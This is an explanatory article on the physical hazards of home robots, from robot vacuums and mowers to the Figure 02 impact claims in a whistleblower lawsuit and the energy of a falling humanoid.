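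Owners do much of what keeps a robot vacuum within its limits. They pick up cables before a run and shut doors. Ideal Home's reviewer lays a ramp over a small step between two rooms because the vacuum can't climb it. A home robot that depends on this kind of help has loose limits on its behaviour, even if its task is fixed.

A vacuum can bump into things while staying within the limits on its behaviour. The cheapest models find obstacles by running into them, as Engadget explains, so contact is part of their normal operation. The Z70 has sensors meant to prevent contact. In nextpit's test it avoided cables reliably but still hit table legs almost every time. An ankle is about as wide as a table leg, so it is likely to get bumped too, unless the camera is better at recognising people than furniture. The low-energy explanation predicts this pattern of frequent mishaps that hardly anyone would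 bother to report.

### Strangers at the controls

In May 2024, one or more hackers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in homes across the United States. Australia's public broadcaster, ABC, reported the episode, and its findings were repeated in Global News' *Hacked U.S. robot vacuums are yelling racial slurs, chasing pets* and Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024).

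Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television with his family when his robot vacuum began making a noise like a broken radio signal. The app showed that a stranger was using its camera feed and remote control. Swenson changed the password and restarted the machine, but it soon began moving again, and a voice shouted racial slurs through its speaker in front of his 13-year-old son. On the same day, someone used a Deebot X2 to chase a dog around its owner's home in Los Angeles. Five days later, someone shouted slurs through a vacuum in El Paso at its owner, who eventually unplugged it.

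While the strangers were in control, these vacuums had no operating envelope. Someone hostile to the family chose where and when the machine moved. The reported harms were fright, racist abuse and loss of privacy, and neither account mentions a physical injury. If careful limits on behaviour were what kept people safe around vacuums, removing those limits should have been dangerous.

The test is small, however, because only three homes are described in any detail and nobody knows how many vacuums the intruders reached. The intruders may also have had no wish to injure anyone. Swenson guessed that the culprit was a teenager moving from one device to the next. But even a hostile driver could ram a shin with only perhaps 143 N, though as often as the battery allowed. Leaving the vacuum where someone would trip over it was probably more dangerous.

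The vacuum's low energy did not prevent other harms. Swenson kept it on the same floor as the bathroom where his children showered, and he thought being watched silently would have been worse than the shouting. Ecovacs said it found no evidence of hacked accounts or of a breach of its systems. Security researchers had warned the company months earlier. According to Global News, a spokesperson had told TechCrunch that users did not need to "worry excessively". That was reasonable advice about physical injury, but it understated the risk to privacy.

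The potential scale became clearer in 2026, when Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to nearly 7,000 DJI vacuums in 24 countries, including live video, sound and maps of homes. BGR, citing The Guardian, blames a security hole in DJI's servers. Each machine could still physically do only what a vacuum can do. If they had been full-size humanoids, the same hole would have put thousands of heavy machines in people's homes under one stranger's control.

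### What the injury records contain

The best-documented injury from a robot vacuum's own moving parts happened on 3 January 2015 in Changwon, South Korea, when a vacuum pulled in the hair of its 52-year-old owner as she slept on the floor. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) reports that the pain woke her, that she couldn't free herself, and that two paramedics had to release her. She lost several strands of hair but escaped serious injury. The Irish Times' *South Korean woman’s hair ‘eaten’ by robot vacuum cleaner* carried the fire service's photograph of the rescue. *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (Crowe, 2015) reports that the machine ran for more than a minute after it caught her hair. Crowe first called it a Roomba, but iRobot later said it was not one of its models.

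The two-mass model doesn't describe this accident because the brush did the pulling, not the vacuum's movement. A slower or lighter machine with the same brush would have pulled just as hard. Any function meant to stop a jammed brush acted far too late, and the harm was limited because the brush motor was weak. The case also counts against the idea that vacuums are safe because they only touch feet. In South Korea, where people commonly sit and sleep on the floor, a vacuum can easily reach a head.

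Three US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) recalls of robotic pool cleaners concern a different hazard, overheating batteries. *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* lists ten reports of overheating or fire and nine incidents of property damage. *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* lists 19 reports of melting, smoke or fire while charging. Neither lists an injury. *Aiper Elite Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* lists 17 reports of overheating, including one minor fingertip burn.

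These recalls show that most of a small robot's energy is in its battery. The Z70's battery holds 6,400 mAh, according to Vacuum Wars. At 14.4 V, a usual voltage for such batteries, that is about 330,000 J, roughly 1.5 million times the robot's kinetic energy at 0.3 m/s. Hardly any of that energy can go into a collision with a person, but it can be released as heat. The recalls don't show that the recalled machines move safely, because people are seldom at the bottom of a pool with one.

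US injury figures can't show how rare serious harm from robot vacuums is. CPSC estimates national totals from emergency-room records at a sample of hospitals, in a system called NEISS. Among household appliances, CPSC's *NEISS Product Code Comparability Table* (2023) has a single code for vacuum cleaners, in use since 1972, so injuries from robot vacuums are counted with those from uprights. CPSC's summary for 2024 has no line for vacuums of any kind.

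The NEISS sample is also too small to detect a rare hazard. Of its 100 hospitals, 77 reported in 2024. For carpets and rugs, CPSC recorded 5,372 cases and estimated 214,781 injuries from them, so each recorded case represents about 40 injuries. If robot vacuums sent 400 Americans to emergency rooms in a year, NEISS would record about ten cases, mixed in with those from every other type of vacuum.

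The records contain mistakes too. Hospital staff and outside coders review them by hand, and Route Fifty's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026) reports tens of thousands of erroneous data points a year. National Safety Council's *Consumer Product Injuries* adds that the product named in a record may not have caused the injury. The records also miss minor injuries, such as a bruised ankle, that people don't take to an emergency room. CPSC (2026) expects a more automated system to be fully working by the beginning of 2027, which might make robot vacuum injuries easier to find if doctors record that the vacuum was a robot.

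The records are therefore consistent with the claim that serious injuries are rare, but they can't confirm it. The physics is better evidence, because a vacuum that can push with about 40 N and strike with 100 to 200 N would be unlikely to break an adult's bones.

### Trips and falling objects

A robot vacuum's low mass, speed and force protect people much less from trips, because the energy in a fall comes from the person, even if the vacuum is standing still. When a 70 kg adult falls and their centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 550 J, some 3,000 times the kinetic energy of the moving vacuum.

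Rugs give an idea of how serious this can be. Using NEISS data for 2001 to 2008, Rosen, Mack and Noonan (2013) estimated in *Slipping and tripping* that US emergency rooms treated about 38,000 people aged 65 or over each year for falls involving carpets and rugs. Nearly three quarters of the falls happened at home. No similar count exists for robot vacuums, but it would probably be much lower because far fewer homes have robots than rugs. A vacuum is easier to see and hear than a curled carpet edge, but it also turns up in places where the floor was clear a minute earlier.

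A vacuum can also pull down objects in the room. A cable can wrap around its brush or wheels, as Engadget notes, and the vacuum may keep driving. If that pulls a 2 kg lamp off a table 0.7 m high, the lamp lands with about 14 J, more than 70 times the energy of the moving vacuum. Even a very weak robot can release the energy already stored in standing people and in objects on tables, and deliverable energy doesn't include it.

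### A robot mower is slow, but its blade is not

Robot lawn mowers resemble vacuums in most respects. They are fairly light, drive slowly, and often find their way by bumping into things. A 10 kg mower moving at 0.4 m/s has 0.8 J of kinetic energy, so by that measure it looks about as harmless as a vacuum.

The mower has a spinning cutting disc underneath. Suppose the disc has a mass of 0.3 kg and a radius of 10 cm and turns 40 times a second, so its rim moves at 25 m/s. The kinetic energy of a uniform disc is a quarter of its mass times the square of its rim speed, which here is 47 J, about 60 times the energy of the mower's forward motion. The motor also keeps the disc turning, and the limits for blunt contact don't apply to its blades. A single energy figure for the whole mower would hide these differences, so each moving part needs its own calculation.

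The way a robot mower's blades are attached strongly affects how hard they hit. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, which tested 18 robot mowers on dead hedgehogs, distinguishes fixed blades from pivoting ones, which fold into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass. A fixed blade strikes with the whole disc and its motor behind it. A 3 g pivoting blade moving at 25 m/s delivers little more than its own 0.9 J of kinetic energy, though it is still sharp. The study graded damage from 0 to 4 and put mowers that failed to detect a juvenile hedgehog in a separate category. It concluded that meeting a mower could injure or even kill a hedgehog, depending on the model. It couldn't estimate how often such meetings happen or what a live hedgehog would do.

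*Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*, a later study, designed a safety test for mowers. None of the mowers it tested had a camera.

Robot mowers have severely injured small children. Kleine Zeitung's *Bub in Kärnten von Rasenmäher-Roboter schwer verletzt* reports that a robot mower caught the foot of an 11-month-old boy crawling in a garden in Carinthia, Austria. Surgeons in Klagenfurt operated for two hours and said he would need more operations. In 2025 a mower injured the hand of a three-month-old baby, according to Kleine Zeitung's *Mähroboter boomen, Zahl der verletzten und getöteten Tiere steigt*. The article quotes the Austrian road and home safety board, KFV, which says that such accidents are rare but the injuries are severe. The board collected these cases from media coverage, which favours the worst ones, so they can't be used to estimate an accident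 rate.

Even so, mowers are the closest thing to a controlled comparison for the low-energy explanation. Like vacuums, they drive with little force, run unattended, have fallible sensors and belong to people without training. Lifting or tilting a mower should stop the blades at once, but KFV warns that the sensors don't always detect small or flat obstacles, and a baby's hand is small and flat. Babies crawl and put their hands in the machine's path on living-room floors as well as on lawns. The main difference is the mower's fast, sharp blades, which cause injuries that need surgery.

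KFV advises parents to run the mower only while their children are at nursery or school, or at least not playing in the garden. This is a sensible limit, but the family has to enforce it through its schedule. It relies on instructions, which ISO 12100 ranks last among ways to reduce risk.

### A vacuum with an arm

The Saros Z70 has more abilities but still very little strength. Roborock (2025) introduced it with a folding five-axis arm that puts away socks, small towels, tissues and sandals weighing less than 300 g. According to Roborock's product page, a weight sensor stops the arm from lifting anything heavier. The arm is off by default, and the robot has an emergency button and a child lock.

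The 300 g limit is a protective function because it depends on that sensor. Roborock told BGR's *Roborock Saros Z70 Review* that the arm can bear about 700 g and that its slow movement is a limitation of the design. If the sensor failed, the arm could lift with about 7 N instead of 3 N. Both forces are small beside the 65 N limit for the face, so a sensor failure would make little difference to how hard the arm could press on someone. A maker can accept an imperfect protective function when the hardware is this weak.

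A dropped load is a slightly bigger concern. A 700 g object that falls 30 cm lands with 2.1 J, about nine times the kinetic energy of the Z70 while driving. It would hurt a bare toe, but no more than a sandal dropped by accident, and only someone very close to the robot could be hit.

A weight limit that lets the arm lift a sock also lets it lift a paring knife, a strip of pills or a button battery, though, since all of these weigh far less than 300 g. A vacuum without an arm might push one of them along the floor, but a vacuum with an arm could pick it up and put it in a toddler's toy box. Preventing that depends on the robot recognising what it has picked up, which is a limit on behaviour, and the arm's weakness gives no protection if recognition fails.

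The Z70's arm worked only about half the time in Vacuum Wars' tests. A failed attempt to pick up a sock leaves it on the floor, which is too harmless to need a safety standard. Vacuum Wars also lists 108 kinds of object that the Z70 can recognise, but an ordinary home contains many more.

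## Figure 02: the impact tests described in a 2025 lawsuit

A faulty weight sensor on the arm of Roborock's vacuum is tolerable because the arm's motors are weak. Figure AI, a Californian company founded in 2022, makes a much stronger robot, the full-size humanoid Figure 02, which it introduced in August 2024 for factory work. Figure 02 can carry 25 kg. Holding up that load takes about 245 N, or 123 N per arm if the arms share it evenly, which is nearly double the 65 N limit for pressing on a face. The robot is therefore too strong to rely on weak motors for safety, even without counting the added force of a moving arm.

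The best-known numbers for how hard a Figure 02 can hit come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). His numbers are allegations, and Figure denies them.

### Gruendel's account

Gruendel had worked on robot safety for more than 20 years, partly at Amazon, before he started at Figure on 7 October 2024, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post based on the court filing. Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint at greatest length. Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or risk-assessment process. Brett Adcock, the founder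 and chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, approved his plan to fix this, but told him they disliked written product requirements. If that is true, it matters for the robot's operating envelope, because without written requirements there is little to test its behaviour against.

Early in 2025 Adcock asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel says he wrote a second plan, held a meeting that Adcock skipped, and sent a shorter version that got no reply. In his view the robots could exert extreme force but could not reliably detect people nearby.

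The impact tests followed in July. Gruendel alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He also put the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. In *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Landymore treats the comparison with pain as based on a measurement and the comparison with a fracture as Gruendel's own estimate. The day after the tests, a vice president told Gruendel that he was getting a raise of $10,000 a year. Kalil dates the accompanying review to 29 July, which would put the tests on the 28th.

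Gruendel also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator, narrowly missed the employee beside it and left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the stainless-steel door. The gash is poor evidence of force, because the steel on a refrigerator door is usually well under a millimetre thick with foam behind it, and a hard corner of a robot's hand could tear it with less force than a flat palm would need. If the hand pushed with 1,000 N over those 6 mm, it did only about 6 J of work. The incident is more serious as evidence about behaviour, because the arm made a fast movement that nobody had asked for while a person was within reach. Kalil lists another near miss, in which a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

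Gruendel says he discovered in August that Figure had removed a safety feature because Edelberg "did not like the aesthetic appearance" of it, and that the company also dropped its effort to certify the robot's emergency stop. He wrote to Adcock that the robot could cause permanent injury, got no answer, and urged Edelberg to move staff away from the robots. He also alleges that Edelberg gutted a safety plan that had helped persuade investors, and that he warned colleagues this could look fraudulent. Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, citing a change in business direction.

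### Figure's reply, and what a verdict could settle

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had fired Gruendel "for poor performance" and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". The denial covers his safety claims as well as the reason for his dismissal, but Figure did not publish its own test results with it.

Some of the evidence favours Gruendel. A dismissal for poor performance five weeks after a raise and a warm review needs explaining, and documents should show whether he received them. He also says he was given a different reason for his dismissal. However, as Kalil notes, Gruendel had praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn on 30 June 2025. That post was mainly about the battery and came before the impact tests, so it does little to contradict him.

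A verdict may not settle how hard the robot hits, because Gruendel's claims concern retaliation. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note by the French law firm DDG, explains the legal grounds. One California statute protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Another presumes retaliation when an employer fires someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, unless the employer can rebut it. Gruendel could therefore win even if his force estimate was wrong, as long as it was reasonable. If Figure shows that it had other grounds for firing him, it could win even if the robot is dangerous.

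Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Gruendel wants a jury trial and economic, compensatory and punitive damages. The suit was still pending when CNBC profiled the company in March 2026, according to AllMind's *Meet Figure AI*. No ruling, settlement or trial date seems to have become public by early December 2026.

### Whether the two force claims agree

If a blow's force is twenty times the pain threshold and more than twice the fracture force, the fracture force must be less than ten times the pain threshold. Whether that is true depends on the body region.

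Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *The Perils of Accelerationism*, a ChatGPT summary of the complaint, names ISO 15066 as the source of the pain threshold. A chatbot's summary is weak evidence, but a robot safety engineer would very likely have used those limits. The table shows what several of them imply, and its last column gives the fracture force below which both claims could be true.

| Limit used as the pain threshold | Limit (N) | Twenty times the limit (N) | Fracture force must be below (N) |
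| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Face | 65 | 1,300 | 650 |
| Forehead | 130 | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| Chest, squeeze | 140 | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| Chest, blow | 280 | 5,600 | 2,800 |
| Thigh, blow | 440 | 8,800 | 4,400 |

Alan Nahum and colleagues tested cadaver heads around 1970 with an impactor of about 6.5 cm² and arrived at fracture tolerances of roughly 4,000 N for the forehead, 2,000 N for the side of the skull, 890 N for the cheekbone and 660 N for the upper jaw. These values are cautious, near the bottom of the range of forces at which bones broke. Yoganandan and colleagues (1995) used a larger, rounded anvil on cadaver heads and needed more force, on average about 6,400 N when they pressed slowly and 11,900 N when they struck. The skulls absorbed around 30 J before breaking, whether pressed or struck.

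Gruendel's claims don't fit these measurements if he used the forehead limit, the natural one for a claim about skulls. The skull would then have to break below 1,300 N, which is a third of Nahum's value for the forehead and two thirds of his value for the side of the head. With the face limit, the claims barely fit even the upper jaw, which few people would call the skull. They fit the side of the skull if he used the limit for a blow to the chest, and the forehead if he used the limit for a blow to the thigh.

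Two other explanations could reconcile them. A hard knuckle or metal edge concentrates the load, so it can break thin bone at less force than Nahum's impactor, and an engineer might reasonably have assumed a lower fracture force. The factor of twenty could also refer to pressure, which ISO/TS 15066 limits separately. Twenty times the forehead's pressure limit is 2,600 N/cm², but the force can't be calculated without the contact area. It would be 1,300 N over 0.5 cm² and 7,800 N over 3 cm².

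So the two claims are compatible but do not confirm each other, and the one about skulls is less certain. The robot would be dangerous even without the skull claim, because 1,300 N, the lowest interpretation of the measured claim, is about double Nahum's tolerance for the upper jaw and well above his tolerance for the cheekbone. Olympic boxers in a 2005 study by Walilko and colleagues punched a dummy's face with about 3,400 N on average. If the measured claim means 2,600 N, Figure 02 hit with about three quarters of that force.

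### What the test set-up could change

Journalists covering the complaint have not reported which body region the test represented, the arm's effective mass or speed, the padding on either side, or the measuring device. Each could change the result severalfold.

Suppose that a robot's hand has an effective mass of 4 kg and moves at 3 m/s. In the two-mass model, with the specification's values for the forehead (150 N/mm) and the head (4.4 kg), the reduced mass is 4 × 4.4 / 8.4 = 2.1 kg. The peak force is then

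3 × √(150,000 × 2.1) = 1,680 N

The same swing gives very different readings on other targets.

| What the hand hits | Peak force (N) | Multiple of the 130 N limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forehead, head free to recoil, 10 mm of foam on the hand | 1,590 | 12 |
| Forehead, head free to recoil, no foam | 1,680 | 13 |
| Fixed device with a spring as stiff as a forehead | 2,320 | 18 |
| Fixed steel plate on a stiff force sensor | 6,000 | 46 |

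The assumed stiffness is 20 N/mm for the foam and 1,000 N/mm for the steel plate and its sensor. In this model, a tester who bolted a force sensor to a wall could therefore measure more than three times the force on a person's forehead. DGUV's method avoids this problem by putting a spring of the right stiffness in the device. Whether Gruendel's team did the same is probably the most useful thing the court documents could reveal.

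The real force on a head could also be well above 1,680 N, because once a hard blow has flattened the scalp, the bone underneath is several times stiffer than the model's spring.

Repeating the tests will be difficult because in September 2026 Figure melted down most of its outdated Figure 02 robots at a steel mill in Imatra, Finland, to protect details of the hardware. An outside tester would need a surviving robot or the company's own records.

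### How an arm reaches such forces

In the two-mass model, force is proportional to speed, so a blow at twenty times the force limit requires twenty times the permitted speed. For the 4 kg hand hitting a free head, the permitted speed is 0.23 m/s, so such a blow requires 4.6 m/s.

An arm can reach this without unusual motors because its joints add up. Take a shoulder 0.7 m from the fist and an elbow 0.35 m from it, both turning the same way at 4.4 radians per second, or 0.7 turns per second. The fist then moves at

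0.7 × 4.4 + 0.35 × 4.4 = 4.6 m/s

A boxer's fist is about twice as fast, so "super-human", if accurate, presumably means faster than ordinary human movements. If the robot had moved faster than a boxer's fist, the test should have produced an even larger force.

Gearing increases the effective mass of the fist in an impact. Suppose the spinning part of a shoulder motor has a rotational inertia of 0.0001 kg·m². A gear ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies that by 100 squared, giving 1 kg·m² at the joint. Dividing by the square of the 0.7 m reach gives 2 kg at the fist, so a part small enough to hold in one hand would supply half of the assumed 4 kg. These values are illustrative and do not come from Figure.

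At 4.6 m/s the hand has 42 J of kinetic energy. If the head is free to recoil, 22 J would enter it, about three quarters of what Yoganandan's cadaver skulls absorbed before breaking. If the head were against a wall, all 42 J would enter it. An arm like this could plausibly fracture a skull in the worst case, but producing "more than twice" the necessary force would require a faster or heavier hand, or a harder and smaller contact.

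Braking after contact comes too late to reduce the peak force, as it does for a vacuum with a short bumper. The force in this example peaks about 6 milliseconds after contact, but a motor braking with 250 N at the fist would need 74 milliseconds to stop it. Braking can still keep the arm from continuing to press, which matters when the person is pinned. To reduce the blow itself, the arm has to be lighter or moving more slowly when it hits.

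### Software limits and physical limits

Figure could cap the arm's speed in software whenever a person is within reach. This would be a protective function rather than inherently safe design, because it works only if the joint sensors read correctly, the program has no relevant bug, the cameras detect the person, and nobody raises the limit for a demonstration.

Physical limits don't depend on any of this. A maker could cap the motors' speed by lowering their supply voltage, or choose weaker motors, lighter forearms and lower gear ratios. It could also fit a clutch that slips above a set torque.

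Each of these measures makes the robot less capable. A clutch that lets an arm hold its half of a 25 kg load must also let it press with 123 N, so it cannot bring the arm under the limit for the face. Slow joints make a two-legged robot worse at catching itself when it stumbles. Reducing speed is the better choice, though, since a household robot could fold laundry well with arms limited to 1 m/s. In the model, the 4 kg hand moving at that speed would hit a free forehead with 560 N, about four times the limit. That would hurt and could bruise, but it is below the tolerances Nahum's group found for each of the four bones.

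An emergency stop also protects people, but only to a limited extent. Someone who sees an arm coming needs at least half a second to press the button, and in that time a robot hand moving at 4.6 m/s travels more than 2 metres. The button is useful for what follows the first blow, such as a second swing or someone's hand getting caught in a joint. On a robot that balances on two legs, the emergency stop has to do more than cut the power, because that could make the robot fall.

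Certifying the button still matters because it forces the maker to show how rarely the circuit fails. ISO 13849, the usual standard for safety-related control systems, grades them by dangerous failures per hour. Performance level d, a common grade for industrial robots, allows between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million. Kalil reports that Figure aims to ship more than 100,000 robots over four years. If 100,000 robots each ran for eight hours a day, a system of that grade would fail dangerously between 29 and 292 times a year across the fleet. Few of those failures would coincide with an emergency, but there is no such estimate for an uncertified button.

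The feature that Edelberg allegedly disliked is harder to judge because nobody has publicly identified it, though Kalil describes it as physical. If it was a padded cover, Figure removed a piece of inherently safe design, which would be worse than removing a warning light.

### What Figure has published about its home robot

In January 2025, before the dispute, Figure announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety, led by Gruendel, that would publish regular updates on its testing. His LinkedIn post in June was one of them.

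On 9 October 2025, about five weeks after dismissing him and six weeks before he sued, Figure introduced Figure 03, which it presented as a robot designed for homes. The robot is about 1.7 m tall and has 9% less mass than Figure 02. It has washable textiles over soft materials where the older robot had hard machined parts, and foam of several densities covers places where the joints could pinch a finger. The fingertips can sense a weight of 3 g, and the battery has several layers of protection against faults and fire.

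Most of these are physical measures, and the foam should help with trapped fingers, which is a slow hazard, but it can do much less against a swinging arm. To keep the 4 kg hand within the forehead limit, the padding has to compress by only about 4 mm at 0.5 m/s, but by nearly 15 cm at 3 m/s, which would make it too thick for a glove. Padding of a practical thickness is therefore enough only while something else keeps the arm slow, and on a strong, fast robot that is usually software.

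Figure also said that the new robot's actuators, the motors and gears in its joints, can run twice as fast as the old ones, to move objects faster. If the arm's top speed also doubled and its moving mass fell by 9%, the arm's maximum kinetic energy would be about 3.6 times that of Figure 02's arm. The robot might never move that fast in a home, but the company does not appear to have published a maximum hand speed, a physical limit on it, or any measured contact forces for Figure 03.

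Those numbers are becoming more relevant. Figure had delivered more than 350 Figure 03 robots by April 2026, and in May Adcock said the company would soon lease them to households for around $600 a month. Whatever happens in court, Figure could answer much of Gruendel's complaint by publishing the results of a DGUV-style test for the head, face and chest, with the software limits on and then off.

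## A full-size humanoid that falls

A test of how hard Figure 03's arms can hit would not measure the danger of the robot falling. When a full-size humanoid loses its balance, its whole mass falls from standing height, and limiting its arm speed does not reduce the energy of that fall. Something as ordinary as a wet floor, a seized knee or a dead battery can cause a fall.

### Why an emergency stop can drop the robot

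A factory arm is bolted down, and brakes hold its joints when the power goes out. A humanoid stands with its centre of mass nearly a metre above a base the size of two shoes. Its motors keep the hips and knees from folding and constantly shift the pressure under the soles. Many controllers use the zero-moment point, roughly the spot on the floor through which the floor's upward push acts. The robot stays up while that point is inside the outline of its feet. When the point reaches the edge, the robot starts to tip and has to take a step. Without power, it can't shift the pressure or step, and its knees give way.

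A Category 0 stop cuts power to a machine's motors at once, while a Category 1 stop keeps them powered until the machine has come to rest. The technology chief of FORT Robotics argues in Machine Design that a Category 0 stop may cause a walking humanoid to fall, creating more danger than the hazard that made someone press the button. His company sells safety controllers, but the physics supports him.

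Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes Digit, a humanoid that carries bins in warehouses and factories. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, its third-generation robot still had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over when communication between the two failed. So the company moved the controller on board and added a Category 1 stop, but it still kept every Digit it deployed behind barriers.

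When Digit stops this way, its motors keep their power until it can halt without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This implies that the robot has to end in a pose it can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the onboard controller meets performance level d, a common grade for industrial robots.

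That grade covers the safety controller, but a humanoid's Category 1 stop also needs a charged battery, working joints and a program that can still balance. If any of these has failed, pressing the button can't keep the robot upright. An arm's emergency stop only has to interrupt a current, so it works even if every program on the arm has crashed.

### The fall as a rigid rod

The simplest model of the fall treats the robot as a uniform rigid rod of mass m and height H that pivots at its feet. Its centre of mass starts at height H/2 and ends at the floor, so the fall releases

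E = m g H / 2

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A rod turning about one end at angular speed ω has a kinetic energy of ½ × (m H² / 3) × ω². Setting this equal to the energy released gives ω = √(3g/H), and the head, at distance H from the pivot, reaches the floor at

v = √(3 g H)

A 60 kg robot 1.7 m tall, falling like a rigid rod that pivots at its feet, releases 500 J, and its head lands at 7.1 m/s. An object dropped from the same height would land at 5.8 m/s. The head lands faster because the lower part of the rod, near the pivot, can only move slowly and passes some of its energy to the top.

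The table applies the formulas to six robot sizes. The last column gives half of each robot's weight, which is roughly the load on someone trapped under its upper end while its feet are still on the floor.

| Robot | Mass (kg) | Height (m) | Energy released (J) | Head speed (m/s) | Half its weight (N) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small humanoid, like Unitree G1 | 35 | 1.3 | 223 | 6.2 | 172 |
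| Light full-height humanoid, like 1X NEO | 30 | 1.68 | 247 | 7.0 | 147 |
| EngineAI PM01 | 42 | 1.38 | 284 | 6.4 | 206 |
| Typical full-size humanoid | 60 | 1.7 | 500 | 7.1 | 294 |
| Neura 4NE1 | 80 | 1.8 | 706 | 7.3 | 392 |
| Agility Digit 5 | 129 | 1.8 | 1,140 | 7.3 | 632 |

Head speed doesn't depend on mass and rises only with the square root of height, so the heads of all the robots in the table land at 6 to 7.5 m/s. The energy released varies fivefold. A light robot of adult height releases half as much as the typical one, and slightly more than a much shorter but heavier robot.

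Unlike a rod, a real robot usually buckles at the knees, which lowers its centre of mass before the body tips, and its arms may catch part of the load. Walking at 1 m/s adds 30 J to the 60 kg robot, and the motors can add more if they are still driving the joints to recover balance. So 500 J is a fair estimate of the energy available in the fall, though the person underneath won't absorb all of it.

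A person nearby also has little time to get out of the way. A 1.7 m rod that starts from rest, leaning 10 degrees, takes about one second to reach the floor, and it covers most of the angle in the last half second.

### How much of the energy reaches a person

A standing adult interrupts the fall early. Suppose the top of the 60 kg robot hits an adult's chest 1.3 m above the floor. The robot is then leaning at 40 degrees, has released 118 J of its 500 J, and its head is moving at 3.4 m/s. The effective mass of a pivoting rod at its tip is a third of its total mass, here 20 kg. The two-mass model from ISO/TS 15066, with 40 kg for the chest, gives

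reduced mass = 20 × 40 / 60 = 13.3 kg

transferred energy = ½ × 13.3 × 3.43² = 78 J

About a sixth of the fall's energy therefore enters the chest, which is still about 50 times the specification's 1.6 J limit. The peak force in the model is nearly 2,000 N, seven times the limit for a blow. Real chests resist fast blows more stiffly than the model's spring, so the exact force is uncertain.

A head absorbs less energy than a chest because it is lighter and recoils more easily, but it also tolerates less. If the same robot falls on someone sitting on a sofa with their head 1.2 m above the floor, it hits the head at 3.8 m/s and the head absorbs about 27 J. The cadaver skulls in Yoganandan's tests absorbed around 30 J before they broke.

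The adult hit in the chest would be pushed back at about 1.1 m/s. Many people could recover with a quick step back, but a frail person might fall, which would be a second accident. The robot would still be falling with most of its energy left. Some people will also try to catch the robot as it tips because it is expensive, which would put them under it.

The worst position is on the floor, where a baby plays or someone who has just been knocked over lies. If the head of the 60 kg robot comes down on the chest of an adult lying there, the robot arrives at 6.6 m/s with 441 J. The floor stops the person from recoiling, so the chest has to absorb nearly all of that energy. With the specification's chest stiffness, the model gives a force of 4,700 N and a compression of 19 cm, almost the full depth of a chest 20 cm thick. The ribs would break long before that, so this case is far outside what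 the specification's spring can represent.

The robot then stays where it fell. If half of the 60 kg robot's weight rests on the person, the load is 294 N, about twice the 140 N limit for squeezing a chest. If the feet slide and all of its weight rests on the person, the load is 589 N. A healthy adult can lie under that for a while and push the robot off, since it weighs no more than another adult. A toddler can't, and an elderly person living alone might have nobody to lift it off. The robot may press harder still if it tries to stand, so it needs to detect that it has fallen on someone before it starts getting up.

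### Brooks on stiff legs and small robots

Brooks adds a hazard that the rod model leaves out. People store energy in their tendons as they walk and recover it on the next step. Today's humanoids have stiff legs, and when they start to tip, they pump large amounts of energy into those legs to keep their balance. If the robot recovers, its feet push the extra energy into the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, its feet have nothing to push against, so its metal legs swing free and hit anything in their way hard.

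A leg with a mass of 8 kg and a length of 0.85 m, swinging from the hip at 8 radians per second, carries 62 J if treated as a rod, and its foot moves at 6.8 m/s. That is an eighth of the energy of the fall, but if the foot hit a head that was free to move, about 38 J would go into the head. The leg could also hit someone standing behind or beside the robot who had reason to think they were clear of the fall.

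Brooks bases his warning about small humanoids on his rule that the energy a robot has to put in grows with its mass. If every length grows by a factor s, the energy grows by s³, so a robot 50% larger in every dimension would need 3.4 times as much.

This understates the energy of a fall. Brooks scales the force, but energy is force times distance, and the distance also grows in proportion to s, so the energy grows as s⁴. A robot that is 50% larger falls with 5 times the energy, and one that is twice as large falls with 16 times the energy, not 8. The energy used for balancing also grows as s⁴ if the larger robot makes the same movements in proportion. Brooks's factor of 8 is right only for limbs that move at the same speed in metres per second on both robots.

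Brooks's comparison also depends on what counts as a small humanoid. A true half-size copy of the 60 kg robot would be 0.85 m tall, weigh 7.5 kg and release 31 J in a fall, so people have good reason to feel fairly safe beside it. But many of the small humanoids on sale today are about 1.3 m tall, three quarters of adult height, and a 35 kg one releases 223 J. A proportional 1.7 m version of that robot would weigh 78 kg and release about 650 J, roughly three times as much. The increase in danger from today's small humanoids to full-size ones is therefore smaller than his factor suggests, mainly because the small ones are already dangerous if they fall on someone.

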